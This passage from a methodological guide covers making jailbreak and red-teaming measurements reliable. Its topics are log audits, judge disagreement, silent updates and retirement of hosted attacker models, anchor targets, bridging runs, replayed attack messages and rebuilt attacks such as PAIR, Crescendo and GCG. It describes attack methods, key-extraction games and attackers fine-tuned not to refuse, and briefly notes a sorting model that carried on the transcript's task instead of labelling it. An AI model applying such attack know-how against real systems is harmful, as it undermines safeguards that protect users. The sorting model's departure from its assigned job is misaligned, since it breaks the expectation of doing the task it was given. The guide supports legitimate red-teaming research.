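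2. Save every message, the raw error texts, the settings sent with each call, and the judge's full input and output. Inspect Evals' *Best Practices for Evaluations* also recommends recording each attempt's duration, its configuration version and the reason it ended.

3. Check that every planned conversation has a record, including those that the program retried. Erdem's program deleted and repeated runs in which every step had failed, but it missed the overload errors because it had already labelled them refusals. Deleted attempts should stay in the log, since nobody can audit them otherwise.

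4. Compare the settings in the saved requests with the planned ones, separately for each model. Look at a late turn as well as an early one, to see whether the attacker and the target still received the full history.

5. Look for empty messages, repeated error texts, very fast replies and unusually long or short conversations. Plot successes and errors against time. A cluster of either is a reason to read the conversations around it.

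6. Read some conversations in full, chosen at random from the successes and from the failures. Check in each that the attacker was still pursuing its goal at the end. If 60 randomly chosen failures contain no attacker faults, the share of such faults among all failures is probably below 5%. Goals that no attacker ever reaches deserve a look too, as the goal itself may be broken. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, found faults in 25 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. Without those tasks, the agents' average rate of success in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The fault can also lie in the program around the agent. The team behind *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) found a major bug in one such program and removed its results from the analysis.

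7. If there are too many conversations to read, have a language model sort them, and check its labels against a person's. The check should include conversations that the model did not flag. A keyword search is cheaper but misses a lot. Dubois and colleagues searched security transcripts for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", and found that some clear refusals contained none of these. They also found that a sorting model sometimes carries on with the task in the transcript instead of labelling it.

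8. Count the unreadable verdicts, then have a second judge score the saved replies. Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, did this with Garak, an open-source tool for testing models' vulnerabilities. The two judges disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six. Where judges disagree that much, a person should read the replies.

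9. Tabulate the faults by target, goal and time, and apply the rules from step 1. Report the number of faults of each kind beside the success rate, and give the rate with attacker failures counted and with them dropped. If the two rates lead to different conclusions, fix the fault and run the affected comparison again, with all its targets, instead of choosing between them.

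## What happens when a hosted attacker model is updated or retired

Suppose the tester at the library repeats the same measurement every few months. The attacker got a code word in 40% of conversations in March, but in only 20% in September. The logs show no errors, and there were enough conversations to rule out chance. The attacker and the judge are *hosted* models, which run on a provider's servers. The drop could be because the provider changed either of them over the summer, or because the chatbot became harder to trick.

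### Four kinds of change

| Change | What the tester notices | Effect on a series of measurements |
|---|---|---|
| An alias moves to a new version | Usually nothing | Later results come from another model |
| The serving system or a safety filter changes behind the same name | Usually nothing | Some or all later results come from a different configuration |
| The provider withdraws a snapshot | Requests fail, or go to a replacement | The series ends, or continues with another model |
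| The account loses access | Requests fail | Only people with the right account can continue |

A *snapshot* is a dated, fixed version of a model, and an *alias* is a name that the provider can redirect to a newer version. Google moved the alias gemini-flash-latest to a preview of Gemini 3 Flash in January 2026, and to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May. A tester who used that alias from New Year to the summer therefore ran three different attacker models under the same name.

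A model name that includes a version number can also end up pointing to a different model. Google released gemini-3.7-flash on August 13, 2026. Since October 8, it has automatically redirected requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The attacker's program keeps working, and its configuration file still gives the old name.

Changes to a model are harder to notice when its name stays the same, because the provider may not announce them. The provider might compress the model to save memory, fix a bug, or add a filter that declines suspicious requests. Such a filter is designed to catch attack messages, so it could affect an attacker much more than it affects ordinary users.

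Access can also depend on the user. In September 2026 Google limited its Gemini 2.5 models to users who had actively used them before. The original tester could still run a Gemini 2.5 attacker after that, but a new team trying to reproduce the result could not. Some models are restricted from the start. OpenAI's *Changelog* describes cybersecurity tiers open only to approved defenders, and Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* describe a cybersecurity version of Gemini 4 Neon that is also limited to approved users. Terms of service can restrict use too, and they kept Monteuuis and colleagues from sending jailbreak prompts to Claude.

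### Why a changed attacker can look like a safer target

The success probability for a goal depends on the whole configuration, so a change in any of the three models can change it. Suppose the new version of the library's attacker refuses to write attack messages in half of its conversations and performs as before in the rest. The success rate falls from 40% to 20%, as the tester saw, even though the chatbot hasn't changed. An updated attacker could also be more effective, which would make an unchanged chatbot look less safe than before.

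If the chatbot itself runs on a hosted model, its robustness may really have changed without any action by the library. The measurement is then correct, but it would be a mistake to credit the improvement to the library's latest safeguard.

Changing the judge model changes the number of attacks counted as successful, even when every conversation stays the same. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse et al., 2025) gives an idea of how large this effect can be. Evertz, Risse and colleagues rebuilt a published hate-speech detector, whose paper had named its model only as "GPT-4", and ran it with three model snapshots. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from their reported accuracy, precision and recall.

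| Snapshot | Hateful posts detected | Normal posts wrongly flagged | Measured rate if 40% are truly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-0613 | 82% | 7% | 37% |
| gpt-4-0125-preview | 41% | 1% | 17% |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 62% | 5% | 28% |

The last column applies the earlier formula for judge error to a hypothetical set of attack replies. Changing only the judge's snapshot would cut the success rate by more than half. Hate-speech detection is a different task from judging jailbreaks, so the size of the effect may not carry over, but the cause probably does. The two newer snapshots have a higher threshold for labelling something hateful. For example, gpt-4-0613 classed a post insulting unvaccinated people as hate, while GPT-4.1 classed it as merely toxic. Judges of jailbreaks have to draw similar lines between harmful and borderline replies.

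### The snapshot experiment in *Chasing Shadows*

In another experiment, Evertz and colleagues used a game much like the library example. They put a secret key in the model's instructions, told the model to keep it confidential, and counted an attack as successful if the key appeared in the reply. They tested each snapshot with about 1,000 attempts, spread evenly over 16 types of prompt-based attack, and drew the instructions at random from 1,000 differently worded versions. The table adds the shutdown dates from OpenAI's *Deprecations* and its later list of upcoming shutdowns.

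| Snapshot | Attack success rate | Shutdown date |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | 4.63% | September 28, 2026 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 | 16.11% | October 23, 2026 |
| gpt-4-0314 | 9.56% | March 26, 2026 |
| gpt-4-0613 | 8.05% | October 23, 2026 |
| gpt-4-1106-preview | 1.81% | March 26 or October 23, 2026 (listed twice) |
| gpt-4-0125-preview | 2.13% | March 26, 2026 |
| gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09 | 2.31% | October 23, 2026 |
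| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 1.01% | October 23, 2026 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 0.10% | January 14, 2027 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 0.20% | January 14, 2027 |

The later GPT-3.5 Turbo snapshot revealed its key more than three times as often as the earlier one, a gap of over eight standard errors, so newer snapshots aren't always safer. GPT-4o's fall from about ten successes to one or two is probably also a real change.

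Chance could explain the other differences, although Evertz and colleagues call them notable. The two GPT-4 snapshots differ by 1.5 points, with a p-value of about 0.2, and the three GPT-4 Turbo snapshots are within half a point of one another.

This experiment shows that two snapshots sold under one name can respond very differently to the same input. However, it varies the target, not the attacker, and uses fixed types of prompts instead of an agent that reacts to replies. An attacker's refusals and word choice come from the same kind of training as the target's responses, so they could plausibly shift as much, but the experiment doesn't measure that.

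It also shows how quickly such results become impossible to repeat. The paper appeared in December 2025, and a year later only two of the ten model snapshots it used remain available. Both are due to shut down in January 2027.

### The same attack with a different attacker model

Running one attack with successive versions of the same hosted attacker against a fixed target would directly test the effect of an update, but no such test seems to have been published. The closest evidence comes from studies that swap one attacker model for another, such as the PAIR experiment in which the success rate ranged from 69% to 88%.

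*Reject, Remember, Retry* compared two hosted attacker models, Mistral Small and Mistral Large, on several published multi-turn attack methods. The two models, both from February 2024, differ in size and are not successive versions. The same open model judged every run. On HarmBench goals, averaged over six targets, switching from the smaller attacker to the larger one raised GOAT's success rate within five runs from about 7% to 10% but lowered Crescendo's from about 8% to 4%. A tester can't assume that a more capable model will be a stronger attacker, because the program around it may suit one model better than the other.

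The effect also differed between targets. When GOAT's attacker was changed from the smaller model to the larger one, its success rate rose from 4.4% to 13.3% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet but fell from 5.6% to 4.4% against Claude 3 Haiku. The two targets look about equally robust with the smaller attacker, but Sonnet looks three times as vulnerable as Haiku with the larger one. The percentages fit a set of 90 goals, so Sonnet's increase would be from 4 goals to 12. This is borderline evidence, particularly because it is the largest of many such differences. If the difference is real, a provider that pointed an alias to a different model mid-study could reverse a ranking of targets.

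### Silent changes and the history of ChatGPT drift

The best-known study of drift is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, 2023). It found that the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% in March 2023 to 10% in June (cited in Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, *Test Before You Deploy*, 2026).

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton objected that this measure didn't show that the code had gotten worse. The June version tended to wrap its code in formatting marks, and the test tried to run the marks along with the code. They objected similarly to a test of whether GPT-4 could recognize prime numbers. All the numbers in the original test were prime, so a model that couldn't recognize primes would appear to lose that ability if it switched from usually answering "prime" to usually answering "not prime".

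These are good objections to the claim that GPT-4 had become less capable, but a change in output format can still cause problems for a tester. If an attacker's program requires messages in a certain format and a new model version adds a line of explanation, the program may send the target nonsense or stop with an error, and either one lowers the success rate.

The study compared two dated GPT-4 snapshots, although Chishti and colleagues describe the fall as happening without any version change. A user who had pinned the March snapshot would have seen no difference until it shut down, but the alias "gpt-4" moved from that snapshot to the later one. The same two snapshots appear in the table above, with success rates of 9.56% and 8.05%. Because those rates barely changed while the study's measure fell sharply, a drift check has to use the attacker's own task.

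Some later evidence does concern models that changed while keeping the same name. Chishti and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 post-mortem on three bugs that affected Claude Sonnet 4 while its interface stayed the same. One misrouted up to 16% of requests, and another inserted stray characters into replies. If misrouting affected each call independently with a 16% chance, 83% of conversations with ten attacker messages would include at least one affected message. Real faults probably cluster on certain users or servers, so fewer conversations would be affected, with more affected messages in each.

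Chishti and colleagues also saw a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 pass all its tests one day and fail one the next, and they suggest a silent infrastructure change. They ran each prompt three to five times, by hand through the web interface, so ordinary sampling variation explains the result just as well. Tschisgale and Wulff found daily and weekly cycles in a fixed GPT-4o snapshot, which is stronger evidence because it rests on far more data.

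A provider could also compress a hosted model, storing its weights with fewer bits per number to save memory, without changing the model's name. Evertz and colleagues tested compressed copies of downloaded open models. The full version of CodeLlama 7B revealed its key in 18% to 19% of attempts, compared with 15% for a 4-bit copy from the distributor Ollama and 58% for a 4-bit copy from another distributor, TheBloke.

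Despite this, few papers identify their models precisely enough for a reader to know which version ran. Evertz and colleagues examined 72 papers on language models and security from 2023 and 2024, and found that 53 never gave details such as the snapshot or the level of compression, while another nine gave them only in part. None of these papers discussed the problem.

### Notice periods and retirement dates in late 2026

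| Provider | Stated minimum notice | A recent case | Requests after the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months for general models, 3 for specialized ones, as little as 2 weeks for previews | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1: 3 months, ending January 14, 2027 | Fail |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Opus 4.5: 60 days, ending January 22, 2027 | Fail |
| Google (Gemini API) | No general minimum in its release notes | Gemini 4 Argon: 2 weeks, ending December 15, 2026 | Often go to a newer model |

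OpenAI's stated minimum notice for retiring models such as GPT-5 and GPT-4o is six months, but it reserves the right to give less for safety or compliance reasons. It gave GPT-5 the full six months, until December 11, 2026. It gave GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions three months, and its list of shutdowns doesn't include a reason.

Attackers built by fine-tuning an OpenAI model become unavailable when OpenAI retires the base model. They will also be hard to rebuild on a newer model, because on January 6, 2027, OpenAI will stop letting even existing self-service customers start new fine-tuning jobs.

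Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists the earliest date the company may retire each active model. For Claude Opus 5.5 it is September 22, 2027, which leaves enough time for most studies. For Claude Haiku 4.5 it was October 15, 2026, so Anthropic could now announce its retirement at any time, with 60 days' notice. In an older version of *Model Deprecations*, the company promised at least six months' notice.

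Anthropic had already removed the temperature setting from its newer models, and it removed the setting for older models too in the version of its interface dated October 21, 2026. A tester who wants a Claude judge at temperature 0 therefore has to pin both an older model and an older version of the interface. Google marked its own temperature setting as deprecated in July.

Google's practice of rerouting requests from one model to another carries the greatest risk of an unnoticed change. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a site that collects companies' announcements, requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro have gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash since December 1, 2026, and requests for Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Google announced this on November 2. Requests for Gemini 4 Argon, which came out on October 13, will start going to Gemini 4 Carbon just nine weeks after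 its release. Rerouting is convenient for businesses because their products keep working, but an error message would be better for measurements because it would alert researchers to the change.

The same model can have different retirement dates on different platforms. Google Cloud, which sells Gemini models to businesses, blocks new access a month before retirement, and requests for a retired model there typically return an error. In the forum thread *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a user points out that the model had no shutdown date on the Gemini API but an October 2026 retirement date on Google's business platform. Anthropic also warns that Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of its models follow their own schedules. A model retired from its maker's service may therefore remain available elsewhere for a while, though on another company's serving system.

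### Which published attackers can still run

The table covers hosted attackers from studies discussed earlier, with their status in early December 2026 on the maker's own service.

| Study | Hosted attacker | Can a tester still call it? |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR, in its GPT-3.5 version | GPT-3.5 | No. The last GPT-3.5 Turbo snapshot had a shutdown date of October 23, 2026 |
| *AMT-X* | Gemini 2.5 Flash | No. The name now leads to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite |
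| *SEA* | GPT-5.4 | Yes. OpenAI's November list gives no shutdown date |
| *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* | Claude Sonnet 4 | No. Anthropic retired it on June 15, 2026 |
| The same study | GPT-4o-mini | Until January 14, 2027 |
| The same study | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Yes, on the Gemini API |

*AMT-X* is the most worrying case because someone who reran its published configuration today could complete all 42 conversations with a different attacker model and report a failed replication. The original model may still be available on Google Cloud. A customer writes in *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1* that Google announced "Extended Lifecycle Access" for the model from October 2026.

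Claude Sonnet 4 was already being phased out when Erdem published the server-attack study in May 2026, and it became unavailable a few weeks later. PAIR is easier to reproduce than the table suggests, because its strongest results came from Mixtral, whose weights anyone can download.

Target models are retired too. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-5 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic retired Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, 2026, and GPT-5 is due to be retired on December 11. After that, nobody will be able to check on the makers' own services whether the large gap between the two models under X-Teaming was real. *Reject, Remember, Retry* used an open judge that a tester can keep, but two of its six targets, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, are no longer available on Anthropic's own service.

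### Preserved weights and access for researchers

Anthropic acknowledges that when it retires a model, researchers lose access to it for ongoing and comparative studies. It has committed to preserving model weights for the long term, but this helps testers only if they can run the models. Anthropic hopes to make past models public again at some point but gives no date.

Claude Opus 3 is an exception so far, because Anthropic still offers it on the API by request after formally retiring it in January 2026. Anthropic says it intends to grant access liberally, but it isn't promising the same for other models. OpenAI says some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date, through its sales team. That might suit a large company, but other research groups may not be able to get the same access to check a paper's results.

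### Detecting a change

The easiest checks use information the provider already supplies. OpenAI includes an optional shutdown date in its machine-readable list of models, so a program can look it up before each run. The tester should also save the model name and any system fingerprint returned with each reply. A new fingerprint is a reason to investigate, but an unchanged one doesn't rule out a change, because some changes may not alter it.

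The next check is to send the same prompts at regular intervals. For an attacker, the best prompts are saved conversation histories from earlier runs, each cut off just before the attacker's turn. The tester asks the attacker for its next message and records whether it refuses, whether it keeps to the required format, and whether it still pursues the goal. Because the history is fixed, the target can't influence the result.

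Single messages vary anyway, so the tester has to compare distributions. Suppose the tester collects 20 messages for each history in March and 20 more in September. Let k(x, y) be a measure of how similar two messages are, for instance the share of positions at which their characters match. The test statistic is

D = average k within March + average k within September − 2 × average k between March and September

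If the attacker hasn't changed, D should be close to zero. A program estimates how large D gets by chance by shuffling the month labels among each history's 40 messages a thousand times and recomputing D each time. Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin developed tests of this kind in *Model Equality Testing* (2024) to check which model a service is really running.

Comparing token probabilities is a much more sensitive way to detect an update, but many hosted models don't return them. Suppose an update lowers the probability of a particular next word from 73% to 70%. A tester counting sampled words would need about 3,600 samples before the update and another 3,600 after it to detect the change. With token probabilities, the tester can measure the change directly and needs only a handful of calls, to see how much the probability normally varies because of batching.

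Tests this sensitive will also detect changes that don't affect the attacker's success rate, such as a shift to shorter sentences. To find out whether the success rate has changed, the tester needs to test the attacker at regular intervals against an *anchor target*, a model that never changes because the tester runs a saved copy of it on fixed software. The judge needs its own anchor, a fixed set of saved replies that it scores again each time.

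| Scores on the saved replies | Success against the anchor target | Success against the main target | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | May change | May change | The judge |
| Same | Changed | May change | The attacker |
| Same | Same | Changed | The main target |

If the judge has changed, the tester should rescore the anchor conversations with a judge that hasn't before drawing any conclusion about the attacker.

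The attacker should succeed against the anchor in perhaps 30% to 70% of conversations. If it already succeeds in 98%, the anchor can't reveal that the attacker has become stronger. Even with a well-chosen anchor, some problems with the attacker can go undetected. In the ADVERSA study, all three of the attacker's refusals came in conversations with Gemini, so testing with an anchor that behaved like one of the other targets would not have revealed them. Two anchors that refuse in different ways would be safer than one.

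### How large a shift a weekly check of 100 conversations can detect

Suppose the attacker holds 100 conversations a week with an anchor target, two on each of the same 50 goals, and its success rate has averaged 40% over many earlier weeks. If the within-goal variance is 0.16, as in the earlier example, the weekly success rate has a standard deviation of √(0.16/100), or 4 percentage points.

At the 5% significance level, one week's check has an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about 11 points (2.8 times the standard error of 4 points). It would detect a 10-point change about 70% of the time, and would almost certainly detect a change as large as the 19-point gap between PAIR's best and worst attacker models in the first week. If the week were compared only with the week before, the shift detectable with 80% probability would rise to 16 points.

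A weekly check at the 5% level would produce two or three false alarms a year, which is too many. A common alternative is to raise the alarm only when the rate is more than three standard deviations from normal, here below 28% or above 52%. False alarms then come about once in seven years, but small shifts can go unnoticed for a long time.

A running total, which statisticians call a *CUSUM*, detects small shifts sooner. Each week the tester subtracts the rate from 38% and adds the difference, in percentage points, to the total, resetting the total to zero if it becomes negative. The tester raises an alarm when the total exceeds 20. A second total tracks rates above 42% in the same way. The table gives the average number of weeks before an alarm under each method, assuming that the weekly rates vary independently and roughly follow a bell curve.

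| True change in the success rate | Three-standard-deviation limit | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 weeks | 465 weeks |
| 4 points | 44 weeks | 10 weeks |
| 8 points | 6 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 12 points | 2 weeks | 3 weeks |

The two methods work well together, though using both produces slightly more false alarms. Neither detects a 4-point shift quickly enough to protect a short study. To rule out a change that small within a single week, a tester would have to hold about 800 conversations with the anchor, since 2.8 × √(0.16/800) is about 4 points.

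An alarm also casts doubt on earlier results, because the attacker may have changed weeks before the alarm. The saved messages can help date the change. If the attacker's replies to the fixed histories changed abruptly between two weekly checks, results from before then are probably still sound. When the provider announces the date in advance, the tester can avoid this guesswork with a bridging run, which tests the old and new attackers side by side while both are available.

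## Replacing an attacker and repeating a published result

When a hosted attacker is about to become unavailable, a tester can do a bridging run, store an attacker whose weights are public, replay saved attack messages, or switch to a new hosted attacker and accept a break in the series of measurements.

| Approach | What it keeps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stored open-weight attacker | The whole attacker | It becomes weaker relative to new targets |
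| Replay of saved messages | The attacker's exact words | The messages don't adapt to the new target |
| New hosted attacker | The goals and the judge | Old and new results measure different things |
| New hosted attacker with a bridging run | A measured link between the two attackers | The link may not hold for other targets |

### How a stored attacker ages

Anyone with a copy of an open-weight attacker can run it again, whatever its developer later decides. The copy must include the weights, the inference software, and a note of the number format and GPU type. It also needs the *chat template*, the text that a program puts around each message to show who is speaking. Some templates insert the current date, so the same program sends the model slightly different text each day. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for testing how well language models resist attacks, therefore saves every token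 it sends to a model.

Even a perfect copy of an attacker becomes less useful as targets improve. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs with four attack methods, including PAIR and Crescendo. They first fine-tuned the attackers not to refuse. For each pair, they took the highest success rate any method reached on 50 HarmBench goals, with up to 25 attempts per goal.

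They measured capability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test. If a and t are the attacker's and the target's scores, between 0 and 1, the median trend across targets was

log-odds of success ≈ 1.73 × (log-odds of a − log-odds of t) − 0.79

where the log-odds of x are ln(x / (1 − x)). The strongest attackers in the study scored about 0.62. For such an attacker, the formula predicts a success rate of 68% against a target that scores 0.40, 31% against one that scores 0.62, and 9% against one that scores 0.80.

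This is only a rough trend. Four early Llama models were much more robust than their scores suggest, and a weak model trained specifically to attack might do better than its score suggests. But the trend shows why a stored attacker's success rate can fall for years while the tester learns little from it about stronger attackers. Once the rate is close to zero, the tester also can't use it to distinguish good targets from better ones. A stored attacker is still useful for noticing when an updated target has become less robust, and as a fixed reference for checking the rest of the setup.

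A replication should also use the same in-loop judge, although this may matter less. When Panfilov and colleagues changed only PAIR's in-loop judge, success within 25 attempts hardly changed. But more capable judges were better at picking the most promising message, so a test that counted only the picked message would have given a different result.

### Replaying saved messages

*Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (2026), a study of multi-turn jailbreaks, defines a replay as a run in which the attacker's messages stay unchanged and the target generates all its replies anew. In the library example, a saved conversation might continue with "Which of those departments is named after a bird?" If the new chatbot hasn't listed any departments, the question makes no sense, but the program sends it anyway.

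Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide data on the size of this loss in *PsychJail*. They trained a small attacker model to use persuasion techniques over at most five turns, with a separate version for each of four open targets, and tested it on 543 harmful requests. They replayed each version's successful conversations against the other three targets, and also had the same attackers hold new conversations with those targets.

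| Source of the saved conversations | Replay success, share of saved successes | Replay success, share of all goals | Same attacker, free to adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61% | 49% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55% | 51% | 73% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 67% | 54% | 85% |
| Mistral 7B | 41% | 39% | 57% |

The replays included only conversations that had already succeeded once, so the second column isn't directly comparable with the last. The third column corrects for this by multiplying the replay rate by the share of goals the attacker originally reached. After this correction, the success rate for replay is roughly 20 to 35 percentage points lower than for the adapting attacker.

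Replay could weaken other attackers more than the one in *PsychJail*, where most conversations succeeded at the first message and later messages had little history to depend on. Crescendo keeps referring back to the target's replies, so replay would probably weaken it more. Zhang and colleagues classify three of the five attacks they rebuilt as planning their messages in advance, and replay should weaken those less.

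*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) provides a public store of attack prompts, the targets' responses, the verdicts and the settings. Another team can send the same prompts to a new model, or score the old responses with a new judge. Saved prompts can quickly become less effective, however. After the store's release, the success rate of GCG's prompts on OpenAI's GPT models fell to about 5%, probably because of safety patches. A patch against published prompts lowers their success rate when replayed, but it may do little against an attacker that writes new ones.

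For this reason, *JailbreakBench* treats the success rate of reused prompts as a lower bound on what a determined attacker could achieve. Replaying prompts can show that a weakness is still there, but if they fail, that is only weak evidence that it is gone.

### A bridging run with one anchor

Suppose an old and a new attacker each hold eight conversations with an anchor target on each of the same 50 goals. The old attacker succeeds 40% of the time and the new one 52%. With an intraclass correlation of one third, as in the earlier examples, the 95% intervals for these goals are 36% to 44% and 48% to 56%. The shift is 12 points, with a 95% interval from 6 to 18.

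Some months later, the new attacker scores 30% on the main target. It is unsafe to subtract 12 points and report that the old attacker would have scored 18%, even as an approximation.

The bridge has its own error. If the later test also used 400 conversations, the interval around the 18% runs from about 11% to 25%. More conversations with the main target can't remove the uncertainty in the 12 points. The same error enters every later converted result, so averaging ten of them wouldn't reduce it.

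Subtracting a fixed number of points also can't be right across the whole range. The table compares subtracting 12 points with applying the same shift in log-odds.

| New attacker's rate | Minus 12 points | Same shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | −4% | 5% |
| 30% | 18% | 21% |
| 52% | 40% | 40% |
| 90% | 78% | 85% |

Log-odds at least avoid impossible values. But neither method helps if the new attacker's advantage depends on the target, and there is good evidence that it does. In the earlier comparison of GOAT's two attacker models, the larger one did better against Claude 3.5 Sonnet but slightly worse against Claude 3 Haiku. Zhang and colleagues combined parts of Crescendo and X-Teaming into a new attack that outperformed both on 19 of 21 targets.

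*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found similar differences between recent models. A persuasion attack that sends one message and uses no feedback succeeded 7.6% of the time against Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.4% of the time against Fable 5. Tree search, which keeps revising its messages, succeeded between 5% and 9% of the time against every target. Switching from persuasion to tree search would add about 1 percentage point on Fable 5.1 and at least 4.6 on Fable 5.

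### Testing the shift with several anchors

A tester can check whether the shift is constant by using several anchor targets. Suppose the tester repeats the bridging run on five anchors, again with 400 conversations for each attacker on each anchor.

| Anchor | Old attacker | New attacker | Shift in points (standard error) | Shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 16% | +6 (1.9) | 0.54 |
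| B | 25% | 36% | +11 (2.6) | 0.52 |
| C | 40% | 52% | +12 (2.9) | 0.49 |
| D | 60% | 71% | +11 (2.7) | 0.49 |
| E | 35% | 33% | −2 (2.7) | −0.09 |

A standard test for this is *Cochran's Q*. The tester averages the shifts, giving more weight to the precise ones, and then computes

Q = Σ (shift − average shift)² / (standard error)²

If the true shift is the same for every anchor, Q follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of anchors. Here Q is 18.5 with four degrees of freedom, and a value at least that large would occur by chance about once in a thousand times. Without anchor E, Q would be 4.6 with three degrees of freedom (p = 0.2), and the shift in log-odds would look almost constant.

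The tester has no good reason to leave out anchor E, though, because the main target might behave like it. If the main target is similar to the anchors as a group, a rough 95% prediction interval for its shift runs from −10 to +25 points, which is wide enough to make a converted result nearly useless.

A test that finds no variation among the anchors gives only mild reassurance if the anchors are few or similar. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) recommends choosing anchors from across the range of earlier scores and from different model families. Its example is the evaluator METR's measure of how long a task AI models can complete. Between versions 1.0 and 1.1 of the test, a doubling on the old scale corresponded to a factor of about 2.3 on the new one, so a correction that assumed a constant shift would have become less accurate as models improved. The estimate is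 based on seven systems, and its 95% interval only just excludes a constant shift.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Epoch AI and others, places results from many ordinary benchmarks on a single scale. The same could be tried with attackers, but this would require testing many attackers on overlapping sets of targets.

The simplest option is to run the bridge on the main target and leave every result in its original units. The tester reports one series with the old attacker up to the bridge and another with the new attacker from then on. This shows the trend within each series without assuming that the shift is constant. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) likewise recommends testing common anchors under both configurations, on the same tasks where possible. It adds that a bridge only links measurements of the same thing. If the library's chatbot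 includes a filter, for example, a bridge can't turn its results into a claim about the model without the filter.

### When the old attacker is already gone

Suppose the library's old attacker shut down in August and nobody ran a bridge. The 40% from March then can't be compared directly with a September result from a new attacker. The library can still answer its main question, whether its chatbot has become more robust, if someone kept the March version. The tester runs the new attacker against both versions, interleaving the runs, and compares the results for each goal.

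If the March chatbot is also unavailable, the saved transcripts are still useful. Rescoring the March replies with the current judge removes any difference in judging. Replaying the successful March messages against the current chatbot shows which known weaknesses remain, though it can't reveal new ones.

If only the two published rates are available, the tester can report that one configuration gave 40% and another 20%, but can't attribute the drop to the chatbot. Claims that a weakness exists are easier to support. If the new attacker gets the chatbot to reveal word A, word A is at risk, regardless of what the old attacker would have done.

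### How closely rebuilt attacks match the originals

Many attempts to repeat a result start from a paper and perhaps some code. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, presented at ICML 2026, language models rebuilt published attacks. One model wrote a plan from each paper, another wrote the program, and a third checked the program against the plan line by line.

Across 30 attacks, the rebuilt success rates were on average 0.26 points above the published ones. This average understates the individual gaps because gains and losses cancel. The typical gap in either direction was 5.7 points, individual gaps ranged from −16 to +20, and six were larger than 10 points.

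The repair procedure also favoured high rates. If a rebuilt attack fell more than 10 points short, another model looked for the fault and tried to fix it, but there was no similar check on attacks that scored too high. Without those repairs, the average gap would have been 1 to 2 points below zero.

Chance could explain much of the typical gap. Many of the rebuilt rates are even numbers, which suggests 50 goals per test. Two single runs at a success rate of 85% on 50 goals would differ by 4 to 6 points on average. The largest gap, from 68% to 88%, is harder to explain by chance, and the researchers attribute it to better retries and fewer invalid messages. If they are right, the rebuilt attack is an improved version, and its higher rate doesn't show that the original figure was wrong.

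Six of the 30 attacks revise their messages in response to the target, as attacker agents do. Their gaps ranged from 0 to 8.5 points. PAIR, for example, went from 62% to 64%. This is encouraging, but one of the six scored 100% both times, which is a weak test of whether the two programs work alike.

Having the original code made a large difference. For five selected attacks, the average published rate was 77.0%. Rebuilding them from the paper alone gave 66.5%, and rebuilding them with the code gave 86.3%. For a multi-turn attack called GTA, the code added 49 percentage points. The code mostly supplied small details the papers had left out, such as default values and prompt formats.

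The success of a rebuilt attack also depends on who reads the paper. When the researchers had a different language model write the plan for GTA, the rebuilt attack's success rate fell from 100% to 46%. Two teams of people could easily differ as much, and both might believe they had followed the paper.

Matching success rates don't prove that two programs carry out the same attack. The project's ICML slides also compare the original and rebuilt programs on three test cases, using an attack that rewrites requests in the past tense. Both programs got the same outcomes, although one success took two more rewrites in one program than in the other. The researchers also audited four attacks against eight criteria, such as control flow and stopping rules, and scored them between 12 and 16 out of 16.

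### Errors in the original code

Following the original code exactly can also mean copying its mistakes. *AdversariaLLM* reported in November 2025 that several existing tools had errors in how they handled tokens, chat templates and batches. Correcting the token handling raised GCG's success rate by up to 28%, with the same model, goals and attack method.

GCG searches for a string of tokens, but a user of a hosted model can only send text. When the model's software splits that text into tokens again, the end of the attack string may merge with the text next to it, so the model receives different tokens from the ones GCG tested. Older tools missed these merges because they checked only the attack string. In 3,000 runs, checking the whole conversation ruled out 2% more candidates, and 94% of runs contained at least one of these additional candidates.

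Attacker agents write ordinary text, so this particular error doesn't affect them, but the template and batching errors can. With random sampling turned off, a standard function for batching prompts of different lengths matched Llama 3.1 8B's one-at-a-time replies only 19% of the time over 256 tokens. The corrected function matched them 71% of the time. A tester who saw the 19% match rate might have blamed unavoidable rounding, although a fixable fault caused much of the mismatch.

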